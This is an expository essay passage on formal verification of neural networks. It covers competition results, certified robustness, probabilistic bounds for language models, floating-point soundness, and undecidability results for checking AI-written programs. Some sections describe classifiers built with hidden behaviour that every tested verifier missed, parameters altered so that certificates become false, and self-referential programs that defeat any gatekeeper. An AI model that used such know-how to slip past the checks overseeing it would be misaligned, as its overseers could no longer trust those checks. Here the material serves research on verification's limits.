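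How hard a claim is to prove depends on how the network computes its function as well as on the function itself. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* discusses a theorem that for any network there is another that computes almost the same function and for which interval arithmetic gives almost exact bounds. But the second network is likely to be exponentially large. A more practical option is to train a network from the start so that its bounds are tight.

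### The 2026 competition

The best evidence of what verifiers can do comes from their annual competition, VNN-COMP, which began in 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams submitted a verifier that year and one withdrew. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues compared thirteen verifiers on rented computers of equal cost.

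The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a claim and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right.

α,β-CROWN won. It solved 3,164 problems, or 93.8 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It gave one wrong answer and left 208 problems, or 6.2 percent, unsolved. Second was Vibecheck, which solved 3,108 with no wrong answers. Its developers at Stony Brook University had it written in two months by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third with 2,679 and also made no mistakes. NeuralSAT solved almost as many but gave 94 wrong answers, a count that includes counterexamples that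 failed the organisers' check.

The networks had between about 100 and 138 million parameters. This table gives the results of α,β-CROWN on six of the 24 groups of problems:

| Network | Parameters | Claim | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control systems with safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | The system stays within its limits | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Similar sentences get the right class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
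| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice follows ten rules | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small pixel changes leave the label the same | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small pixel changes leave the label the same | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Small pixel changes leave the label the same | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The most substantial claims are about the smallest networks. Claims about control systems cover every state in a bounded region, rather than small areas around a few examples. One condition is that a system in a certain set of safe states will still be in that set after the next step. Applying this repeatedly shows that the system stays safe at every later time. Other problems in the competition concern whether a network's predictions for a power grid respect physical limits, and whether a larger input always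 gives a larger output.

Difficulty depends on more than a network's size. The vision transformers are tiny, but they use more complicated operations than ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this group of problems, had also removed those that a simple method could solve. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change. Of the 208 problems that α,β-CROWN left unsolved, 200 involve image classifiers. No verifier proved any claim about one group of traffic-sign classifiers, although α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples in 45 problems.

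α,β-CROWN's overall score of 93.8 percent also depends on the choice of problems. The entrants vote on which groups of problems to include in the main track, and nearly a third of the problems are about the sentence classifiers. Without those, its score would be 90.9 percent.

A more serious reason for caution is that the organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. They can check a counterexample by running the network, but they accept "holds" unless another verifier finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, tests many sample inputs and searches around the most promising ones. Its "holds" is a well-supported guess, as its developer acknowledges, but the organisers credited it with 204 such answers. The verifier ACT answered "holds" for all 200 vision-transformer problems, although it solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 problems. The α,β-CROWN team left out nearly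 all the problems with known counterexamples when it assembled the vision-transformer set, so wrong answers there could easily go unnoticed.

A few groups of problems test the verifiers themselves. One group turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks, and a second hides counterexamples where the usual searches are unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer was in the second group. The organisers eventually want verifiers to supply a checkable proof with every "holds" result, so that nobody has to trust the verifier.

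### Larger image classifiers

Most of the image problems concern robustness around a single picture. A proof that small changes to one photograph of a stop sign cannot alter its label does not cover other photographs. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the percentage of test pictures that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier can prove that small changes do not change the label.

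Ladner and colleagues report that a network trained to be easy to verify labelled 83.5 percent of test pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Its certified accuracy was 66.0 percent for changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel. Training a similar network for changes of up to 8 levels reduced the share labelled correctly to 57.2 percent, and its certified accuracy for those changes was 35.5 percent.

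The largest certified models rely on a simpler bound. A function has Lipschitz constant K if changing the input by some distance never changes the output by more than K times that distance. The output of f changes by at most 1 for each unit of x, so K = 1. At x = 0.5 the output is 1.5, which is 1.1 above the limit, so f is safe for every x within 1.1 of 0.5. The guarantee extends to x = 1.6, exactly where f reaches 0.4. But if the verifier adds up the steepest slopes of the two ReLU terms, it gets K = 3 and guarantees safety only within 0.37 of 0.5. For g, the slope inside the notch is as steep as 2001, so the bound guarantees safety only within 0.00055 of 0.5.

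The method is useful only if K is small and the verifier knows it accurately. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) achieved this with image classifiers of one to two billion parameters, while most earlier classifiers of this type had at most 32 million. The LipNeXt layers use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing distances, so each of these steps has a constant of exactly 1. Computing a certificate requires only K and the network's score for each label, so the classifier can produce one for every new picture as it arrives.

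Still, the certified changes are small. Hu and colleagues report certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, within a distance of 1, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to a picture's numbers. If a picture consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, a distance of 1 allows one number to change from 0 to 1, or all of them to change by about 0.0026, which is less than one step on a 256-shade scale.

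### Language models

The sentence classifiers in the competition are the closest in subject to chatbot safety. One decides whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. For each sentence, the researchers generated variations with the same meaning, used a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the resulting points. Each claim was that the classifier gives every point in the box the right class, and 61 percent of these claims were false. A proof covers every point in the box, but a new variation could fall outside it, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

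*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies bounds to a complete language model, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from 2019, which represents each token as an embedding of 768 numbers. The paper tests whether the most probable next token stays the same when every number in a prompt's embeddings can change by up to 0.002. The method certified this for 45 of 50 prompts when comparing only the 20 most probable tokens, and for 20 of 50 when comparing the whole vocabulary. These results are not full proofs, because the calculation estimates part of the error from samples and doubles that estimate as a safety margin.

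The changes are also too small to turn one prompt into another. According to Zhang and colleagues, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3 to 7 percent of the size needed to replace a token with its nearest neighbour. Each certificate therefore covers infinitely many lists of numbers, only one of which corresponds to text that a user could type.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use input sets that contain real alternatives to a sentence, namely every version made by replacing words with synonyms. They verify how closely a simpler, more readable network imitates one layer of a language model, because their verifier cannot yet handle the whole model. They suggest checking each block of layers separately, then showing that every possible output of one block lies within the set of inputs already verified for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the verified set is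 about five times too small for this. Some robustness claims are also false no matter how good the verifier is. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token 21 percent of the time.

Conversations can also be any length. A proof can cover them all if the model reads its input step by step and the verifier finds an interval that the model's stored value cannot leave at any step. Suppose the stored value starts at 0 and, after each symbol (0 or 1), becomes the average of the old value and the symbol. The average of two numbers in [0, 1] is also in [0, 1], so the value stays in that interval for strings of every length. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tests this approach on small two-layer models. The approach worked for models specially trained for one task. For ordinarily trained models, the bounds were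 too loose by factors of about 100 to 100,000.

Other researchers bound the probability of a bad answer to one prompt at a time, which works for much larger models. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this for five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. A fixed program checks whether an answer is acceptable, for example whether it leaks private information. The verifier builds a tree of possible answers, always extending the most probable unfinished one. Suppose the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 0.60, and the unacceptable ones 0.05. The remaining 0.35 is still unclassified, so the probability of an acceptable answer must be between 0.60 and 0.95. Exploring more answers narrows this range, and the bounds are valid whenever the verifier stops.

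It is easier to prove in this way that a prompt is risky than that it is safe. To show that at least 1 percent of answers are unacceptable, the verifier only has to find unacceptable answers with a total probability of 0.01. To show that at least 99 percent are acceptable, it has to find acceptable answers with a total probability of 0.99, which can require a very large number of answers because each one may be improbable. If a model writes 100 tokens and its most probable token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, even the most probable answer has a probability of only about 0.00003. *BEAVER* therefore emphasises how many prompts it can prove to be risky, up to 7.6 times as many as a comparable method based on sampling. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates only a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, so it can show that a model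 is unsafe on a prompt but not that it is safe.

### How far this is from "never gives dangerous advice"

The claim that a chatbot never gives dangerous advice covers every possible conversation. *BEAVER* handles one prompt at a time, and there are far too many prompts to check individually. A proof would have to cover huge sets of prompts at once, as interval arithmetic covers ranges of numbers. The certificates for GPT-2 each cover a region around a prompt, but that region contains no other prompt.

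Larger regions would create a different problem. A stop sign is still a stop sign after its pixels change slightly, so it should keep the same label. Changing one word of a question, however, can change the right answer. "Can I mix bleach with water?" and "Can I mix bleach with vinegar?" differ by one word, but the second mixture releases poisonous chlorine gas, so a model that provably gave the same answer to both would be dangerous. Robustness is therefore a poor substitute for safety in language models, and the specification has to describe which answers are acceptable for which questions.

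Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. Their guarantees are relative to the program that judges the answers. If that program is a classifier that overlooks dangerous advice written as a poem, the verifier can correctly prove that a model's answers nearly always pass, even if many are dangerous poems. The claims a verifier can prove are much narrower than harmlessness, such as a limit on how often a model's answer to one particular prompt will contain an email address.

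## Whether the proof covers the system that runs

The proofs about f treat x as a real number and assume exact arithmetic. The robot's computer uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of binary digits and an exponent, and it rounds the result of every operation to a number it can store. In the common 32-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.00000012, so if x is 0.00000001, the computer adds it to 1 and gets exactly 1.

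The claim that f(x) is greater than 1 for every x strictly between 0 and 1 is therefore true of the function on real numbers but false of the program. The safety claim is true of both, because the exact output is never below 1 metre, the limit is 0.4 metres, and rounding changes the output by less than a millionth.

Rounding can also reverse the order of two outputs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use instead of ReLU. For real numbers, a larger x never gives a smaller result. But in 32-bit arithmetic, 15 gives 0.9375 and 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994, because the computer rounds the second denominator up.

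Most verifiers prove theorems about the function a model would compute in exact real-number arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA among these verifiers.

### The order of addition

The result of a rounded sum can depend on the order in which the computer adds the numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* illustrates this with 64-bit (double-precision) numbers. Between 2⁵³ and 2⁵⁴, this format can represent only even numbers, so a computer that rounds down turns 2⁵³ + 1 into 2⁵³. If it works from left to right, it gets 0 for 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, but 1 for 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, because it does the subtraction first. Exact arithmetic gives 1 both times.

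A layer of a network may add up thousands of products, and the file that describes the network does not fix the order. The order depends on the chip, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes together. This last factor is why some chatbots answer differently when a server is busy.

*No Soundness in the Real World* distinguishes theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if, whenever it returns "holds", the claim is true of the function computed in full precision. It is practically sound for a given deployment environment if, whenever it returns "holds", the program's output in that environment always meets the specification for every input in the domain that the computer can store. The environment includes the number format, the hardware, the software and every order of operations that might occur.

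Suppose a verifier applies interval arithmetic to 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. No step needs rounding, so it gets [1, 1], which is correct for the exact sum. But a computer that adds the 1 before subtracting outputs 0, which is outside the interval. If the verifier had used the computer's order, it would have put 2⁵³ + 1 in [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2] and the final result in [0, 2], which contains both answers.

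The researchers prove that interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the computer. If the order is unknown or varies, the verifier has to find an order that gives the lowest or highest possible result, which they suspect is NP-hard. Verifying in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the sum would also come out as 1.

The researchers built image classifiers that misbehave only in a particular environment, then tested eight verifiers on them: MIPVerify, MN-BAB, β-CROWN (which is part of α,β-CROWN), GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. One classifier labelled 98.11 percent of handwritten digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. Every verifier missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the four kinds of classifier. The kind that was hardest to detect did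 not misbehave in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, but the kind that reacts to the number format did, and all eight verifiers missed it.

### Accidents and attacks

Rounding is much less of a problem in networks that nobody has tampered with, but it can still make a proof wrong. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found pairs of nearly identical pictures that an ordinarily trained network classified differently, although MIPVerify had proved that it would classify them the same way. They had to search for pictures at the very edge of what the verifier could prove. They also found that different implementations of the same network made different rounding errors, so each needed its own search.

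Murray looked for similar errors in a certifier that does its own calculations in exact arithmetic and has a formal proof of correctness. For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for changes of up to about two millionths, measured as a distance between pictures. There were none among the certified test pictures for changes of 0.14 to 0.3, the sizes usually tested.

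Murray then altered the classifiers' parameters to enlarge their rounding errors. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, but the search refuted 24 of its 9,549 certificates and 7.9 percent of the CIFAR-10 classifier's. The certifier could not detect the change because the altered networks are almost the same as the originals in exact arithmetic. A user who trains a network and verifies it honestly therefore faces much less risk from rounding than one who downloads a network from a stranger.

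Even unintentional numerical errors can be serious. Manino and colleagues mention that errors in converting between number types caused the loss of a 370-million-dollar rocket and the deaths of military personnel when an air-defence missile failed.

### What counts as a counterexample

Rounding also makes it harder to decide whether a claim has been refuted. Before 2026, the organisers of the VNN-COMP competition accepted a counterexample if it met the required conditions to within a small tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.0001 and the claim, which is true, is that f is at least 1 on [0, 1]. One verifier might answer "violated" and return x = 1.00005, where the output is 0.99995. This would count as correct because the input is outside the domain by less than the tolerance. Another verifier might prove the claim and answer "holds", which would also count as correct. The tolerance in effect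 enlarges the domain, and the claim is false on the larger domain.

Under the new rules, which Ladner and colleagues describe, a counterexample's input must be exactly in the domain. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and check the output. If the output violates the specification without any tolerance, the counterexample is correct and any verifier that answered "holds" gets a penalty. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the verifier that returned the counterexample still gets full points, but the others get no penalty.

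Two verifiers can therefore still earn points for contradictory answers. If the claim is that f is at least 1, the input x = 1 is in the domain and its output of 1 satisfies the claim, but is within 0.0001 of violating it. A verifier that returned this input as a counterexample would get full points. A verifier that proved the claim would too, and could no longer be penalised for it. The organisers kept the tolerance for outputs because ONNX Runtime also rounds, which may make a mathematically valid counterexample narrowly fail the check.

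For the same reason, the verdict on a counterexample very close to the limit can depend on how the network is run. Using a fixed version makes the verdict repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still have no correct answer independent of the implementation.

Part of the difficulty was that the competition's claims did not specify which kind of arithmetic they were about. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version of the language in which people write these claims. The new version requires a number type for every input and output and allows claims explicitly about real numbers, so a reader can tell which theorem the verifier was supposed to prove. However, ONNX, the usual file format for the networks, still has no formal definition of what its operations compute. A working group began writing one for part of the format in 2024 but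 has not announced a release date.

### Fixed-point arithmetic

One way to avoid the problem is to use fixed-point numbers, which are whole multiples of a fixed fraction such as 1/256. Adding them requires no rounding, so the order makes no difference unless a total becomes too large to store. If the robot used steps of 1/256, there would be only 257 inputs from 0 to 1. The computer would calculate f exactly for each, and a tester could try them all.

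The disadvantage is that converting a network changes the function it computes. Rounded to the nearest multiple of 1/256, the constants 0.700, 0.701 and 0.702 in g become 179/256, 179/256 and 180/256. With these constants the notch disappears, and from x = 180/256 upwards the output is about 7.8 metres higher than that of f. The converted network meets the specification that g violates, but it makes the robot keep about 9 metres away from people for nearly a third of its sensor's range. Engineers therefore have to verify the converted network, not the original, and check that it still does its job.

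Larger networks are not easy to verify even when they use only finitely many numbers. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that verification is still NP-complete for a fixed precision.

### Modelling the rounding

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code written in C, with known correct answers. On average, the verifiers were right on 11 percent of the problems, wrong on 3 percent, and gave no verdict on the rest. About one in five of their verdicts was wrong, even though the largest network had only 170,000 parameters.

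*TorchLean* (2026) defines 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit inside Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Researchers can then use Lean to prove theorems about the rounded calculation. But Lean's own fast floating-point operations are outside its logic, so researchers cannot prove anything about them in Lean without extra assumptions. *TorchLean* keeps the fast calculation separate from the proved one and states what the user has to trust.

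Verifiers designed for neural networks can also add an allowance for rounding at every operation, but these allowances build up from layer to layer. Murray tested GPUPoly, a verifier that does this, on five image classifiers. In the 32-bit setting, its certified accuracy was at most 0.02 percent on four of them, while the same method without the allowances for the network's rounding reached 41 to 74 percent on those four.

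### A margin larger than the rounding error

Murray proposes a method that needs less computation, which calculates a bound for exact arithmetic and then makes a single allowance for rounding. The certifier starts with a Lipschitz constant K for the gap between two labels' scores, so changing the picture by a distance of at most ε shrinks the gap by at most Kε. An ordinary certifier checks that the winning label leads every other label by more than Kε. Murray's certifier requires a lead of more than Kε + E, where E covers the rounding errors for both the original picture and any changed picture within ε of it. E is valid for any order of adding the products in a layer, so the certifier works without information about which order the computer uses.

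Fewer pictures get a certificate because of the extra requirement. In 32-bit arithmetic, certified accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.6 percentage points on five of the six networks Murray tested, but on CIFAR-10 it fell from 36.0 to 17.0 percent. The certifier can tighten E by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the difference, and this raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.5 percent. In 16-bit arithmetic, where the relative rounding error of each operation can be about 8,000 times larger than in 32-bit arithmetic, the method certified no pictures. This is a serious limitation because specialised AI chips may favour 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, as Manino and colleagues note.

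The method also depends on the computer following standard rounding rules. TensorFlow, a machine learning library, replaces some very small results with zero, so Murray ran the networks with other software. Some chips also combine several operations into one, which Murray's theorems do not cover. A proof checker has confirmed the theorems, but nobody has proved that the Python program that issues the certificates implements them correctly.

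### A premise about the machine

These proofs are about mathematical objects, however realistic the arithmetic. The function f is certainly at least 1 for every real x from 0 to 1, and a similar proof could establish the corresponding claim about a 32-bit version of f. But to conclude that a particular robot will set its distance to at least 0.4 metres, we must also assume that its computer loads the right parameters, performs the right operations and rounds as modelled in the proof. This assumption is empirical, like the one in the robot's world model that nobody approaches faster than 1.5 metres per second.

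Engineers can also prove parts of this premise, such as that the compiled program follows the formula or that the chip's design rounds correctly. But a chip design is a mathematical object, and engineers can find out only by observation whether the physical chip in the robot matches it, with no manufacturing defect and no bit flipped by radiation.

Engineers often have good evidence for the premise. They can test a chip's arithmetic with many other programs, which can give them reason to trust the robot's computer even on inputs nobody has tried with f. This evidence is weaker if somebody builds a network to exploit a rare difference in how computers calculate, because ordinary programs may never reveal that difference.

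Engineers can also make the premise easier to check by keeping the software version, the number format and the order of operations constant. The conclusion then applies only to that setup. After a software update, the theorem is still true, but someone has to check the premise again.

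## Which safety questions have a general checking procedure

A verifier may return "unknown" only because it ran out of time or computed bounds that were too loose, and a better verifier might settle the claim. But for some classes of questions, no verifier can answer every question correctly, no matter how much time and memory it has.

A class of questions is decidable if a single mechanical procedure always ends with the right answer to any question in the class. It is semidecidable if some program can eventually establish every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". "Does this program ever print the word hello?" is semidecidable, because anyone can run the program and wait. Decidable classes also differ greatly in how fast the time or memory needed to answer a question grows with the question's length, which here means the length of the model's description and its specification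 together.

### ReLU networks

Safety questions about ReLU networks are decidable if the parameters are fractions and the specification uses only linear inequalities, such as "the output is at least 0.4". Bollig proves this by writing out the on and off cases of every ReLU, as a solver does, and joining them layer by layer into a formula for the whole network that is not much longer than the network itself. The formula is in linear real arithmetic, a language for statements about real numbers that allows addition and multiplication by constants but not multiplication of two unknowns. An algorithm can determine whether any statement in this language is true, so it can also determine whether a network sorts every list of five numbers correctly, or whether two networks always choose the same label.

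Deciding whether any input violates a network's specification is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The violation problem is in NP because, if any input violates the specification, one with reasonably few digits does, and running the network on that input confirms the violation.

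The network f helps to show why the problem is as hard as any other in NP. Between 0 and 1, f(x) − 1 is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, so a larger network can use it as a penalty for every value in between. Now take a logic puzzle in which a, b and c are each true (1) or false (0), and one of the conditions is "a or not b or c". The expression

1 − ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A network can add up one such expression for each of the puzzle's m conditions and subtract the penalties. Its output reaches m only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast way to check that the output always stays below m would therefore be a fast way to solve all such puzzles, which is already known to be an NP-complete problem. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove that verification stays NP-complete even if no layer has more than four neurons.

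A single input is enough to show that a network is unsafe, but nobody has found a kind of safety certificate that is always short, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A branch-and-bound proof, for example, can be exponentially long.

### Sigmoid and tanh networks

Some networks use smooth functions such as tanh or the sigmoid σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1) instead of ReLU. Nobody knows whether safety questions about these networks are decidable. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that statements about real numbers are decidable if they involve only addition, multiplication and order. In the 1950s he asked whether this is still true if they can also involve eˣ.

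*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that Tarski's problem is equivalent to verifying networks that use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the rarer NLReLU, defined as ln(ReLU(x) + 1). One half of the proof is simple because y = σ(x) means the same as (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ, so a procedure for Tarski's problem would also answer questions about networks.

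For the other half, they have to express Tarski's statements as questions about networks. They start from an identity that holds for every x between 0 and 1:

σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x) = ln x.

Here σ⁻¹(x) is the number whose sigmoid is x. Verification checks whether any set of values satisfies all the constraints, so the constraints can use such inverses regardless of the direction in which the network runs. Logarithms can then be used to express multiplication, since ln(ab) = ln a + ln b.

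The proof depends on the last term on the left of the identity, which comes from NLReLU. For networks that use only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, Isac and colleagues show that verification is decidable if the answer to Tarski's question is yes, but a negative answer would not settle whether it is decidable.

Tarski's question of whether the theory of the real exponential field is decidable was still open in late 2026. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie had shown that it is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. That conjecture limits the equations that can hold between numbers and their exponentials. In March, Berarducci and Gallinaro's *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (2026) gave a new proof that needs the same assumption. In September, *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still described decidability as a conjecture. In November, Bournez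 and colleagues wrote that exact verification for smooth functions rests on "contested hypotheses".

This gap in knowledge makes little difference to engineers. Suppose the claim is that a sigmoid network's output is at least 0.4 on a bounded domain. If the lowest output is below 0.4, a search over finer and finer grids will eventually find a violation. If it is above 0.4, interval arithmetic on smaller and smaller pieces will eventually prove the claim. Both searches might run forever only if the lowest output is exactly 0.4, as interval arithmetic did with the claim that f is at least 1. The problem becomes decidable if a verifier may give either answer when the lowest output is very close to 0.4. Bournez and colleagues prove that this version is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and most other common functions, even with six neurons per layer.

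### Transformers

The networks above take a fixed number of inputs, but a transformer can read text of any length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformer encoders, which read a whole text and return one result, such as whether an email is spam. They asked whether a given encoder accepts at least one text. A verifier must answer this kind of question even for very simple safety claims, such as that an encoder never accepts a message in the wrong format.

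| Length of text | Arithmetic | Does the encoder accept any text? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Exact | Undecidable |
| Unlimited | Number of digits grows slowly with the length | Undecidable |
| At most n tokens | Any that a computer can carry out | Decidable, but NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete |
| Unlimited | Fixed number of digits | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

The unlimited case is undecidable because a long enough text can record every step of a program's run. Attention, which lets a transformer compare distant parts of a text, can be used to build an encoder that accepts only correct records of complete runs. Such an encoder accepts some text exactly when the program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. Sälzer and colleagues build the encoder using tiling puzzles, which can represent program runs.

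If texts have at most n tokens, a verifier could in principle check them all. The difficulty of the problem depends on how the question writes n. If it writes n as n separate marks, a violating text is no longer than the question, and the problem is NP-complete. If it writes n in ordinary digits, a limit of a million tokens takes only seven digits, so a violating text can be exponentially longer than the question, and the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME is like NP except that the certificates may be exponentially long. Mathematicians have proved that no method solves all NEXPTIME problems quickly, but they only suspect that this is true of NP-complete problems.

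Fixed-width arithmetic has an effect similar to a length limit. It can represent only finitely many numbers, so the numbers that represent positions in the text must eventually repeat, and the encoder cannot keep track of an arbitrarily long record.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, studied a different simplified transformer, in which each attention step picks out a single position. They prove that determining whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is determining whether two of them accept the same texts. EXPSPACE-complete problems are the hardest ones that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory, and under standard assumptions, solving them takes doubly exponential time. These two problems are so hard because a transformer whose size grows only as a power of N can check a count that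 runs up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, which is about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ for N = 10.

A small model's only violations of its specification may therefore be on texts too long for anyone to store. The claim that the model meets its specification on every text would then be false, even though no user could enter such a text. Limiting the claim to texts up to a set length makes it easier to check and closer to how the model is actually used.

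### Running a program, then doing the forbidden thing

The number of steps a network runs can affect the difficulty of checking in the same way as length. Bournez and colleagues ask whether a small ReLU network ever reaches a forbidden region when each output becomes its next input, as in a controller that acts repeatedly. With a limit on the number of steps, this problem is NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete, again depending on how the limit is written. Without a limit, it is undecidable, because even a network with four neurons per layer can simulate any program when run repeatedly.

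Turing's result has a short proof. Suppose a program D could always determine whether a given program halts (eventually stops). Write a program G that runs D on G's own text, then loops forever if D outputs "halts" and halts if D outputs "runs forever". D's output is wrong in both cases, so no such D exists.

Similarly, no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has the safety property of never calling delete_file. Given any program p, we can build a new program that runs p in isolation, so that p cannot affect anything outside, and calls delete_file if p halts. The new program calls delete_file exactly when p halts, so such a procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, credits this construction to Alfonseca and colleagues.

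Henry Rice generalised the result in 1953. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property depends only on what a program computes, then no procedure can determine for every program whether it has the property. To prove this, suppose a program that runs forever without output lacks the property, and a program q has it. Then "run p, then behave like q" has the property exactly when p halts, so a procedure that could check every program for the property could also determine whether any program halts, which is impossible. If the silent program has the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.

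*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) points out that the theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. Any text editor can check, for example, whether a program contains the word delete_file.

### Which answers observation can establish

Pérez-Acle examined what a checker can still establish about one side of such a question. In this setting, an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. There are three rules:

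- Prohibition: the program never performs a certain forbidden operation.
- Confidentiality: the program publishes the same output whichever of two secrets it receives.
- Response: the program eventually answers every request.

Violations of the prohibition are semidecidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program and wait for the forbidden operation. Compliance is not semidecidable, because if it were, the gatekeeper could search for evidence of violation and of compliance at the same time. One search would always succeed, so whether a program complies would be decidable.

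Neither compliance with a confidentiality rule nor violation of it is semidecidable, meaning that no general procedure can confirm every case of either. For example, a program might publish its secret only if an arbitrary computation p halts. It complies exactly when p never halts, which no general procedure can confirm. A second program publishes 0 immediately if its secret is 0. If its secret is 1, it runs p first and publishes 0 only if p halts. This program violates the rule exactly when p never halts, because it then produces an output for one secret and none for the other. An observer who sees no output cannot tell whether the program is slow or will never publish anything.

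The same holds for response, the rule that every request is eventually answered. Suppose a program handles request number n by running p for n steps, then loops forever if p has halted and answers the request otherwise. This program answers every request exactly when p never halts. A program that instead runs p to completion before answering any request breaks the rule exactly when p never halts.

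Pérez-Acle also proves when one side of a rule about visible behaviour is semidecidable. It has to be possible for a program to generate a list of finite records such that the programs on that side are exactly those whose behaviour matches a record on the list. A finite record can show that a program performed a forbidden operation, and nothing that happens later can change that, but no finite record can show that the program never will. Pérez-Acle therefore advises rule writers to require a visible action, such as publishing a signed statement before acting. But a program can meet this requirement and still cause harm after the statement, so such a requirement cannot replace every prohibition.

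Because compliance with the prohibition is not semidecidable, any sound method of certifying safe programs fails to certify infinitely many of them. Pérez-Acle shows how to build such a program for any given method. The program, q, searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A certificate for q would be false, so a sound method never produces one. The search never ends, so q never performs the operation and is safe. It is only slightly longer than the program that checks certificates.

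### Time limits and random programs

If every program must stop after T steps, all three rules become decidable, provided the response rule covers a fixed number of requests. The gatekeeper can run the program for T steps on each relevant input.

Pérez-Acle's time-limit theorem shows that no checker that is always right can be much faster than simulating the program for all T steps. If one were, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong whenever it finished with enough of the T steps left for the program to do this. The program can be short even when T is enormous, because it only has to contain the digits of T. Pérez-Acle built such programs to defeat eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, and only the checker that simulated the program for the full T steps was right.

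Every real computer is finite, so in principle questions about it are decidable. A machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states. If it runs for 2ᵐ steps without outside input, it must repeat a state, and it then loops forever. Running it for 2ᵐ steps therefore shows whether it will ever perform the forbidden operation. But for a program that uses one kilobyte of memory, this is about 10²⁴⁶⁶ steps, and the time-limit theorem rules out a fast method that works for every program.

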